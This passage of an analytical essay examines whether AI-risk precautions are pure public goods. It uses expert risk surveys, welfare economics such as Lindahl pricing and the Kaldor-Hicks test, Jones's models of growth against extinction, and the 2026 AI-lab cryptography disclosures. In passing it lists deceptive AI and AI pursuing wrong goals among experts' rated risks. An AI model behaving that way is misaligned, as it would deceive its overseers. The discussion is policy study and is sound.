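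Premise 1 fails for a seizure of power. If a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country, its members would presumably gain by their own standards, so Lᵢ would be negative for them. Their loss if the seizure is prevented deserves no sympathy, but the exception still matters because some of the people best placed to seize power with AI are the officials and company heads whom governments would rely on for precautions against it.

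### What 272 experts rated as catastrophic

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries which of these catastrophes worried them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

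The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

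The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
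| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Reckless competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without further efforts, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. With further efforts, the chance was still 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. It fell by 8 points to 9% for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and it didn't drop below 5% for any risk.

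These percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk often consider extreme outcomes more likely than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. They also note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though one of those tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people. The order of the risks is also somewhat uncertain, because the margins of error overlap.

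The definition of "catastrophic" is more relevant to Premise 1 than the percentages are. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people alive, and $100 billion is roughly $12 per person, so an event could pass either threshold and leave most of humanity unharmed. Two of the risks that stayed above 10% despite pragmatic efforts, concentrated power and inequality, are distributive by definition. Contrary to the argument, an agency told to prevent everything on the experts' list would have to decide how to share out AI's benefits.

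The experts also thought that some groups were much more exposed than others. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, they typically gave members of the public and users of AI a 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and companies that supply data and computing power a 2. They considered finance, information and national security more vulnerable than farming or hotels. When everyone in the study had to choose the three risks that concerned them most, only 27% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If experts disagree this much about which catastrophe to worry about, then preventing catastrophe is a vague goal.

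A defender can avoid these problems by restricting the argument to extinction and permanent loss of human control, but the experts would then have authority over far fewer dangers than most proposed laws cover.

### Who has to act

Public goods also differ in how people produce them. Suppose that three countries put 9, 5 and 1 units of effort into safety. How safe the world is depends on how their efforts combine:

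- With total effort, the level of safety is the sum, 9 + 5 + 1 = 15. An extra unit helps equally wherever it comes from.
- With a weakest link, the level is the smallest effort, 1. Only the third country can raise it.
- With a best single effort, the level is the largest, 9. The other two countries could do nothing at all without making any difference.

Blomquist and colleagues apply all three to AI. They compare shared standards for assessing safety to the limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. Unsafe development, like an infectious disease, can start in one place and endanger everyone, so every place where developers work needs basic monitoring. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as it should, might need only one successful team.

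Each case calls for a different policy. Where total effort counts, every country has a reason to let the others pay, so governments need to agree on each country's share. Where the weakest effort counts, careful countries have to help or put pressure on careless ones. Where the best single effort counts, it makes sense to concentrate money on the strongest team, and one rich country may find it worthwhile to pay for everything. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in that position a "privileged group". The problem then is that whoever makes the breakthrough may be able to decide who else can use it.

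Preventing extinction probably involves more than one of these. A single team might discover how to keep very capable AI under control, but the discovery would protect people only if every developer of such systems used it. Imagine ten developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If nine of them adopt a method that cuts each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% and the tenth refuses, the total risk falls to about 1.9%. The nine have made the world much safer, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the tenth developer, and if that developer is abroad, a national agency has no authority over it.

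For that reason, even a perfect expert regulator in Washington could not supply the whole public good. It would need foreign governments to cooperate, and they would want a say in the terms. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if everyone describes AI safety as a global responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. The experts in the Delphi study instead assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

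### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

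This case shows how protection against a shared danger works in practice when only a few people understand the danger, although it was not a catastrophe and, with luck, will not lead to one. Could anyone be excluded from the protection while the details stayed secret?

Nobody could be excluded from the protection that secrecy gave. As long as potential attackers did not know the method, everyone who relied on the vulnerable cryptography was safer, whether or not they had heard of the problem. Publishing the details for the sake of openness would have put them all at risk. In this case, keeping the knowledge excludable helped to provide a public good.

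Secrecy may not last, however. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, and they pointed out that others besides American labs are doing research. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relayed an Axios report that AI labs had told the National Security Agency (NSA) they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. People who use the old cryptography therefore need to replace it, and some had a considerable head start.

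The US government knew about the discovery first. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The rest of Europe seems to have been told less. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), which summarises a Politico article, reports that European officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public with little reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected the most important facts to reach Europeans late.

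The public warning came on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Anyone could read the guidance, although the agency had written it mainly for classified and military systems. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they were able to. Switching to better encryption later does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied, so every month of advance notice had some value.

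In principle, anyone can use the remedy, because the new standards are public. Many people will not have to do anything. The British agency's chief technology officer told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of the country's internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates would get the improvement that way. But an organisation with old equipment may have to buy new hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

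So the protection was partly excludable. Everyone shared the benefit of secrecy, but a few governments had the information early, and the speed of the repair depended on money and staff. Cryptographers could judge how dangerous it would be to publish the method, but they had no special competence to decide whether Britain should hear before Belgium, which was a question about alliances. The warnings also had winners and losers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged in value while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

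### Protection that people can buy

Replacing old encryption is a form of resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Resilience is attractive partly because it can work even if somebody else fails to control a dangerous model.

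But resilience is much less of a public good than human survival is, because it can protect some people and not others. A hospital that keeps spare equipment and paper copies of its records protects its own patients. A rich city can pay for a water system that engineers can run by hand if its computers fail, while a poor city may be unable to afford one.

Some organisations will need such barriers soon. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Keyfactor who expected the move to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money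 or staff. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but his claim seems right.

Some of the benefit of resilience goes to people who didn't pay for it. A water plant that stays open saves the neighbouring hospital from an emergency, and a company with secure computers is less likely to pass malware to its customers. Buyers tend to ignore these benefits when they decide how much to spend, which is a good reason for governments to subsidise resilience or require it. Governments would then have to decide which hospitals and towns to help first.

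Private protection can also weaken support for shared protection. A household that has bought its own door barrier has less reason to help pay for a shared siren. The same could happen with pandemics and cyberattacks, where wealthy people and countries can considerably reduce their own losses. It is much less likely with extinction, because there may be no private protection to buy.

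## Why people who share a benefit can disagree about how much of it to buy

A household that finds the town's siren too quiet can buy a barrier for its own door, but nobody can buy extra human survival for themselves or take less of it than their neighbours do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* makes the same point about national defence and clean air. People differ in how much security they want and how much pollution they will tolerate, but everyone gets the level the government supplies, and nobody can opt out.

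Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, though they may value it very differently. Bread is different because people can each buy as many loaves as they like at the same price. According to Premise 3, supplying a public good is a matter of efficiency, not of dividing gains and losses. Economists define the efficient amount precisely, so we can work it out in an example and see whether there are still gains and losses to divide.

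### Three groups and one precaution

Suppose a government can hold back new AI models for m months while engineers test them. The population has three groups of equal size. The cautious group is the most afraid of a catastrophe, and the moderate group is less afraid. The hurried group also wants to be safer, but it is waiting for something the new models would bring, such as a medical treatment.

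A group's marginal benefit is what one more month is worth to it, after subtracting what it loses by waiting. In billions of dollars, the marginal benefits are:

- cautious group: 12 − m
- moderate group: 6 − m
- hurried group: 2 − m

Each group's marginal benefit falls as the number of months of testing, m, rises, because the first weeks find the worst problems. After two months, the hurried group's marginal benefit is negative because a longer wait harms it more than the extra safety helps. Each month also costs $6 billion for inspectors and idle computers. The government splits this bill equally, so each group pays $2 billion a month.

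Each group wants testing to continue until another month is worth no more to it than the 2 it has to pay. The cautious group therefore wants 10 months, the moderate group 4, and the hurried group none. All three would suffer in a catastrophe and value the first month of testing, but they want different policies.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the efficient amount of a public good in 1954, in an article that Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, describes as a mere two and a half pages long. Everyone benefits from the same month of precaution, so Samuelson's condition adds up what that month is worth to each of them. The government should continue until the sum equals the cost of one more month:

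(12 − m) + (6 − m) + (2 − m) = 6

The solution is m = 14/3, or about 4.7 months, which is not what any of the groups asked for.

A vote would produce a slightly different result, four months. The cautious and moderate groups would vote for four months over any shorter proposal, and the moderate and hurried groups would vote for it over any longer one. This is close to the efficient length only by luck. If the cautious group's marginal benefit rose to 24 − m, the efficient length would rise to about 8.7 months, but the vote would still produce four.

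A group's net gain is its total benefit over the whole period minus its payments. For the cautious group this is 12m − m²/2 − 2m, or 35.8 when m is 14/3. The moderate group gains 7.8, and the hurried group loses 10.9. Together they gain 32.7, more than they would at any other length.

So supplying exactly the efficient amount of a public good can still make a third of the population worse off. In a 1969 paper that Hammond discusses, Samuelson wrote that the same public good might benefit one person, harm another and have no effect on someone else. Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, gives the example of a park, which is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. He thinks that when some people find a public good harmful, providing it begins to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit.

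### Charging each group what it gains

The hurried group loses partly because it pays as much as the others for something it values less. Erik Lindahl's *Just Taxation* (1958) considers how a richer and a poorer group should divide the cost of collective goods, and treats each group's share as a price. What is now called Lindahl pricing charges people according to their own marginal benefit. At 14/3 months, the marginal benefits are about $7.3 billion, $1.3 billion and −$2.7 billion a month, which add up to the monthly cost of $6 billion. The hurried group's marginal benefit is negative, so it receives about $2.7 billion a month instead of paying.

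With these prices all three groups want the same length, 14/3 months, and all three come out ahead:

| Group | Monthly payment, equal shares | Net gain | Monthly payment, Lindahl shares | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 35.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| Moderate | 2 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Hurried | 2 | −10.9 | −2.7 | 10.9 |
| All three | 6 | 32.7 | 6 | 32.7 |

(The three gains under Lindahl shares are equal only because the three marginal benefits fall at the same rate.)

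Even after agreeing on the length, the groups would still argue about who pays. A defender of premise 3 might say that the problem is solved if experts can find a length and a set of payments that benefit everybody, because there is no loser left for a politician to protect. But the cautious group would be 24.9 better off with equal shares, and the total gain is the same either way, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one division to the other.

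Lindahl shares are also not obviously fair. If the cautious group were the poorest, it would still pay most of the cost because it was the most frightened. If the hurried group included the companies whose models created the danger, the people at risk would be paying those companies to wait. That may be acceptable if companies have a right to release whatever they like, but it is hard to justify if the public has a right not to be endangered. The calculation starts from a world without the precaution, so it assumes that the companies are entitled to release their models.

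Economists who study the method accept that it needs a moral defence. *Justifying the Lindahl Solution as an Outcome of Fair Cooperation* derives it from principles of fairness, including that people should make equal sacrifices and not envy one another. Anich and Van Essen (2025), in *Just Lindahl Taxation*, point out that it is easy to construct cases where the method gives an efficient result that most people would consider unjust. They reach fairer outcomes by replacing each person's single price with a schedule of prices, but someone must first decide which outcomes are fair.

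### Can experts find the amount first?

In the example, experts could choose the length and leave politicians to divide the cost, because 14/3 months is efficient however the groups share the cost. This result depends on the assumption that a group's wealth has no effect on what it would pay for safety. But Anomaly notes that poorer people are usually willing to pay less for environmental goods because they have less money. If the cautious group became poorer and its marginal benefit fell from 12 − m to 9 − m, the efficient length would drop to about 3.7 months, even though the models were just as dangerous and the group was just as afraid of them.

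Samuelson knew that his condition allowed infinitely many efficient outcomes, one for each way of distributing welfare. He wrote that one of them is unambiguously best only given a moral judgement about how to compare people's interests. The economist Julius Margolis criticised this approach in 1955. By Hammond's account, he objected that Samuelson's model started with an "ethical observer" who had already found the right taxes and transfers, which assumed away the hardest part of the problem. Margolis denied that public spending could be separated into a political part and a technical part. Samuelson wrote in 1969 that the amount of the public good and the redistribution of income have to be settled together.

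Margolis's claim is too strong for small measures. Spending a few million dollars on incident reports will not change anyone's wealth enough to affect what they would pay for safety, so experts can treat how much to buy and who pays for it as separate questions without much error. But a halt of several years could change which companies survive, what people earn and how much they can afford to spend on safety, and so change the efficient amount.

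### Winners who could pay the losers

Both versions of the 14/3-month precaution are efficient, but only the one with Lindahl shares is a Pareto improvement, because the hurried group loses with equal shares. The cautious group could give the hurried group 10.9 to make up for its loss and still be 24.9 ahead. The equal-shares version therefore passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so.

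The test is named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) wanted a standard that economists could use without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Requiring a Pareto improvement would have met that need, but almost no reform is one, because any ordinary change in economic policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. So Hicks asked only whether the winners could compensate the losers. He wrote that whether they should do so was "a question of distribution", and he did not expect any principle for deciding it to be acceptable to everyone, because people's interests conflict.

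Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, by Feldman, quotes Kaldor's view that whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question", on which an economist had no special authority.

The Kaldor–Hicks test formalizes the looser sense of efficiency, whereas premise 3 and Majone's case for delegation depend on a policy having no losers. Experts can check whether the gains exceed the losses, but Kaldor and Hicks did not think this settled what the losers should get.

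The test is also very permissive. Nine months of precaution would pass when compared with none, even though that is almost twice the efficient length. With equal shares, the cautious group would gain 49.5, while the moderate group would lose 4.5 and the hurried group 40.5. The cautious group's gain would be just enough to cover the others' combined loss of 45. If a tenth of the money were lost in collecting it and paying it out, it would no longer be enough. Hicks warned about this problem, and advised economists to judge each reform together with a plan for compensation and to count any loss of production that the compensation would cause.

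A legislature could turn a Kaldor–Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement by enacting the precaution along with payments to compensate the people it would make worse off. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no reason to believe this always happens, and governments have often failed to compensate the people who lost from free trade.

Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941 that the test can also approve a change and then approve reversing it. Suppose a policy in the riverside town affects the number of sandbag pallets and market pitches. Under the old policy, a householder has two pallets and a stallholder has one pitch. Under the new policy, the householder has one pallet and the stallholder has two pitches. Each would rather have one pallet and one pitch than two of either.

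The new policy passes the test because the stallholder could give the householder a pitch. The householder would then have one of each, and the stallholder would be no worse off than before. But returning to the old policy also passes, because the householder could give the stallholder the extra pallet. Since the test doesn't require anyone to hand anything over, the town could switch back and forth forever, and every switch would count as an improvement.

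Scitovsky's solution was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Feldman regards all such tests as fundamentally disappointing in theory, though policymakers use them anyway and hope that relative prices don't change too much. That hope is reasonable for a new bridge, but less so for a decision about when the world gets much more capable AI, which could change a great many relative prices.

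### Why people may misstate what they want

So far we have assumed that the government knows exactly what each month is worth to each group. In reality it would have to ask, and the groups might not tell the truth.

With Lindahl shares, a group pays according to the value it reports, so each group can gain by misreporting. If the cautious group reported a marginal benefit of 9 − m instead of 12 − m, the precaution would shrink to about 3.7 months, but the group's monthly payment would fall from 7.3 to 5.3 and its net gain would rise from 10.9 to 17.7. If the hurried group exaggerated its losses by reporting −m instead of 2 − m, it would receive 4 a month instead of 2.7, and its net gain would rise from 10.9 to 16. If both groups lied, the precaution would last only three months and the total gain would fall from 32.7 to 28.5.

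If the groups instead pay equal shares, a group's answer does not affect its share of the bill, so the cautious group does best by exaggerating its fears until the government settles on ten months. Even an honest and competent agency could therefore end up with too much precaution or too little, depending on how it divides the bill.

Economists have designed mechanisms that give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. In the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each group states what a proposal is worth to it after costs, and the proposal goes ahead if the total is at least zero. Each group then receives a side payment equal to the sum of what the *others* stated, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. For the 14/3-month precaution with equal cost shares, the honest answers are 35.8 from the cautious group, 7.8 from the moderate group and −10.9 from the hurried group. The cautious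 group therefore pays 3.1, the moderate group receives 24.9 and the hurried group receives 43.6. Every group ends up with 32.7, the total gain for all three, and no group can do better by lying.

The side payments come to 65.3, twice what the precaution is worth, and the government would have to find the money elsewhere. Some cheaper mechanisms make no payments, but they waste some resources and would leave the hurried group without compensation.

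Dishonesty may be a smaller problem than the theory suggests. The economist Leif Johansen argued that there is little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections, and that societies supply far more public goods than they would if everyone tried to avoid paying. Experiments partly support him. Researchers typically give each participant some money and let them put any amount into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. A purely selfish player would put in nothing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions are usually between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group. Contributions decline as people repeat the game.

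An AI agency would probably have more trouble getting honest estimates from companies than from the public. A company would have a reason to overstate how much a month's delay would cost it, because a larger figure might bring a shorter delay or more compensation. The agency would often depend on the company for the evidence.

People can also give misleading answers without meaning to. Anomaly describes surveys that ask how much people would pay for a public good. The answers change with the order of the questions, and in one survey some people said they would pay more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. Respondents may say what they think a good citizen should say. They also have little reason to study the subject, since one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. Surveys about AI precautions are still worth having, but an agency could not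 determine the efficient length from them.

### The minimum that everyone accepts

A defender of premise 3 can stop looking for the efficient level of precaution and argue only for a minimum. People who disagree about whether a precaution should last a tenth month may still agree on the first. If the danger is large and a modest precaution would remove much of it, everyone may want at least that much, and experts could impose it without taking sides.

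A person gains on average from a safety measure if Δp × Lᵢ > cᵢ, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, Lᵢ is that person's loss if one happens, and cᵢ is what the measure costs them. Suppose everybody puts their loss at $10 million, and a measure cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. That is worth $200,000 to each person. If the measure costs some people $50 and others $20,000, they all come out well ahead and would accept it, even though some pay 400 times as much as others. A second measure with the same costs that cut the risk only from 3% to 2.9% would be worth just $10,000 to each person, so those paying $50 would accept it and those paying $20,000 would not.

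In the three-group example, suppose the first four months cost nothing, perhaps because the inspectors and computers would otherwise be idle. Each group then wants the precaution to continue as long as its own marginal benefit is above zero. All three want at least two months, including the hurried group, which wanted none when it had to pay. Up to that point every extra day benefits all three groups, so by Majone's own standard a democracy could leave the decision to experts.

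The groups agree only on the first two months, although the efficient length is still 14/3 months. The hurried group would be as well off with four free months as with none, because its gains in the first two would cancel its losses in the next two. Four months would therefore be a Pareto improvement over none, but if two months were also an option, the hurried group would object to going beyond two. Whoever chooses the options can thus make the same precaution seem acceptable to everyone or divisive.

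Stopping at two months would also favor one group over the others. Compared with four free months, it would leave the hurried group better off by 2, but the cautious group worse off by 18 and the moderate group worse off by 6. An agency that did only what everyone accepted would give the most reluctant group a veto over everyone else's safety.

With billions of people instead of three groups, there may be no minimum that everyone would accept. A dying patient could lose from even a short delay. Others may think a catastrophe so unlikely that they would pay nothing to prevent it. A person who put the chance at one in a million, and the loss at $10 million, would value removing the whole risk at $10. Defenders can realistically hope only that nearly everyone would accept the minimum, and someone then has to decide whose objections to override. That decision is easy for a requirement to report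 accidents, but it gets harder as the burden on objectors grows. The number of objectors depends on how much risk people actually tolerate.

Even complete agreement can be misleading. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) objects that the Pareto principle treats unanimous preferences the same whether or not people have the same reasons for them. Imagine two rival countries considering a joint pause in AI development. The pause would do nothing for safety, but it would let one country overtake the other. The winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 15. Each government is 80% sure it would win, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Both want the pause, although it is certain to cause a combined loss of 5.

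Agreement on a minimum is much more convincing if people share the reason for it. If both countries wanted the pause because they had seen the same evidence that their models were dangerous, their agreement would be good evidence that the pause benefited both. But if each wanted it in the hope of getting ahead, an expert agency could learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether to impose a pause.

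## How much risk different people accept for AI's benefits

The groups that wanted ten months, four months and no months of testing were only an illustration. The economist Charles Jones has built models that derive such disagreements from more basic facts, such as how much people consume and how much an extra dollar would improve their lives. In his models, two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still differ enormously in how much risk they would accept.

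### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year it runs. Society can run it for as long as it likes and then stop. If people are still alive then, they keep the living standard they have reached and the risk disappears.

In Jones's figures, an average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000. With 10% growth, one more year of AI adds $4,000 to her consumption in every later year. If the yearly risk is 1%, she also faces a 1% chance of losing all those years, an expected loss of $2,500 for each. The gain is larger, so she should let the AI run. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to $5,000, which exceeds the gain, so she should stop it.

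In general, let c be a person's yearly consumption (it stood for the cost of a precaution before), and let v(c) be the value of a year of life as a multiple of that consumption. The rule is to continue as long as

v(c) < g/δ

For the average American, v(c) is about 6. When g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, which exceeds v(c), so she continues. As she gets richer, extra money matters less to her and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises, and she stops when it reaches 10.

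How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 if γ is 1, by 4 if γ is 2, and by 8 if γ is 3. Economists call the first case log utility, because satisfaction then rises with the logarithm of consumption. Jones gets these results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

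| γ | Years of AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Someone with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to become 55 times richer, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. Someone with a γ of 2 would stop after four and a half years. Her satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for the average American. If she is an average American, her satisfaction is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes, so she has little reason to risk extinction for more wealth.

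If the yearly risk is 2%, all three people stop at once, because g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones made up both risk figures and thinks either could be right. An expert who underestimated the risk by half could therefore recommend forty years of AI to people with log utility when the right answer was none, while the same mistake would add only 2.4 years for people with a γ of 3.

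### Richer and poorer people

The three people agree about the 2% risk only because Jones chose his formulas so that each gives a value of 6 for the average American. Above and below the average, people with the same γ disagree. When γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and the highest yearly risk a person would accept is g/v(c). With 10% growth, Jones's formulas give:

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
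| Half the US average | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| US average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Double the US average | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Jones concludes that people in poor countries and low-income Americans would be more willing to risk their lives for a higher living standard, and that rich or very risk-averse people would be less willing. But in the table, high risk aversion (a high γ) makes rich people more cautious and poor people more willing to take the risk, because an extra dollar matters so much to someone who has few.

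With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the person with double the average income would want the AI stopped and the other two would want to keep it running, even if all three believed the same safety report.

The formula doesn't work for much lower incomes. At about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, v(c) is zero, which would mean that people don't care whether they live or die. Many people live on less and plainly do care. So the model gives a good reason to expect poorer people to accept more risk, but we can't use it to estimate how much a farmer in a very poor country would accept.

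In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, but their wealth should make them tolerate less. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes ten times the average would accept a yearly risk of only 0.14%. She would accept as much risk as the average American only if her consumption more than doubled every year. If entrepreneurs do tolerate more risk, perhaps extra money loses value unusually slowly for them as they get richer, or they want something else from AI, such as fame or the pleasure of discovery.

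### Who gets the growth

So far we have assumed that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same 10% a year. If each person instead has their own growth rate, gᵢ, the highest risk they would accept is gᵢ/v(c). With a γ of 2, someone on half the average income accepts a risk of up to 4% if her consumption grows by 10% a year. If it grows by 2%, she accepts only 0.8%, about the same as someone on double the average income whose consumption grows by the full 10%. If AI takes her job and leaves her poorer, she shouldn't accept any risk.

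Poorer people therefore have a reason to accept more risk than richer people only if enough of the benefit reaches them. In this example, the poorer person's consumption has to grow at least a fifth as fast as the richer person's.

Many people doubt that they will benefit much from AI. A 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). In Australia, 76% of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years (Xinhua, *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits*, 2026).

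In the model, these expectations matter for safety policy even if they turn out to be wrong. If a government credibly promised to share AI's profits, poorer citizens would have reason to accept more risk. A safety agency does not control taxes or benefits, so it would have to guess what elected politicians would do about them in order to work out an acceptable level of risk.

### If AI also makes people live longer

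Jones finds one large exception to his cautious results. In a second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, and medical advances may also cut the death rate in half. These are the highest one-time risks of extinction worth taking:

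| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A short calculation explains most of the difference. Jones in effect discounts each later year by 1%, and a 1% death rate reduces its value by about another 1%, so a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 full years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. People should then accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, even if AI made nobody richer.

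Money raises the acceptable risk far less than a lower death rate does. With a γ of 2, even infinite wealth on the first day would raise it only from 4.9% to 7.1%. A 10% chance of extinction would therefore be much too high to accept for any amount of money, but acceptable for a halved death rate. Medical researchers could help predict whether AI will bring wealth or a halved death rate. The model gives everybody the same death rate, but people who are old or ill need new treatments most urgently.

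Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the risk people accept from AI. Suppose AI brings infinite wealth at once and γ is 2. If there is no medical progress, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people care about. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

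The 91% is hard to believe, and it depends on the ethical assumption in Jones's model that a 10% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would make them more cautious. He also points out that society might do better to delay AI until it could make the technology safer, an option that neither model includes.

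### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together are expected to save one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total and save one life on average. American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

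At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

His baseline has these assumptions:

- If society spends nothing, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now.
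- No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that money can remove.
- People care only about their own lives, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

The best amount to spend in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the value of a life is $5 million, the amount falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions (a Monte Carlo simulation). The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

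These figures are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on safety. After allowing for ageing and discounting, he values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth about 40%. The model seems to include the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten, the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the baseline recommendation would be to spend nothing. The Monte Carlo average must be too high for the same reason.

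Large spending could still be justified, but only on less modest assumptions. With the cost corrected and everything else unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is only 1% but people also give some weight to one future generation, as in one of his variants, the best amount with the corrected cost is about 5% of GDP.

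Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a related model in which a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk, whereas a government has to decide how much to spend on measures that might remove only part of it, or none.

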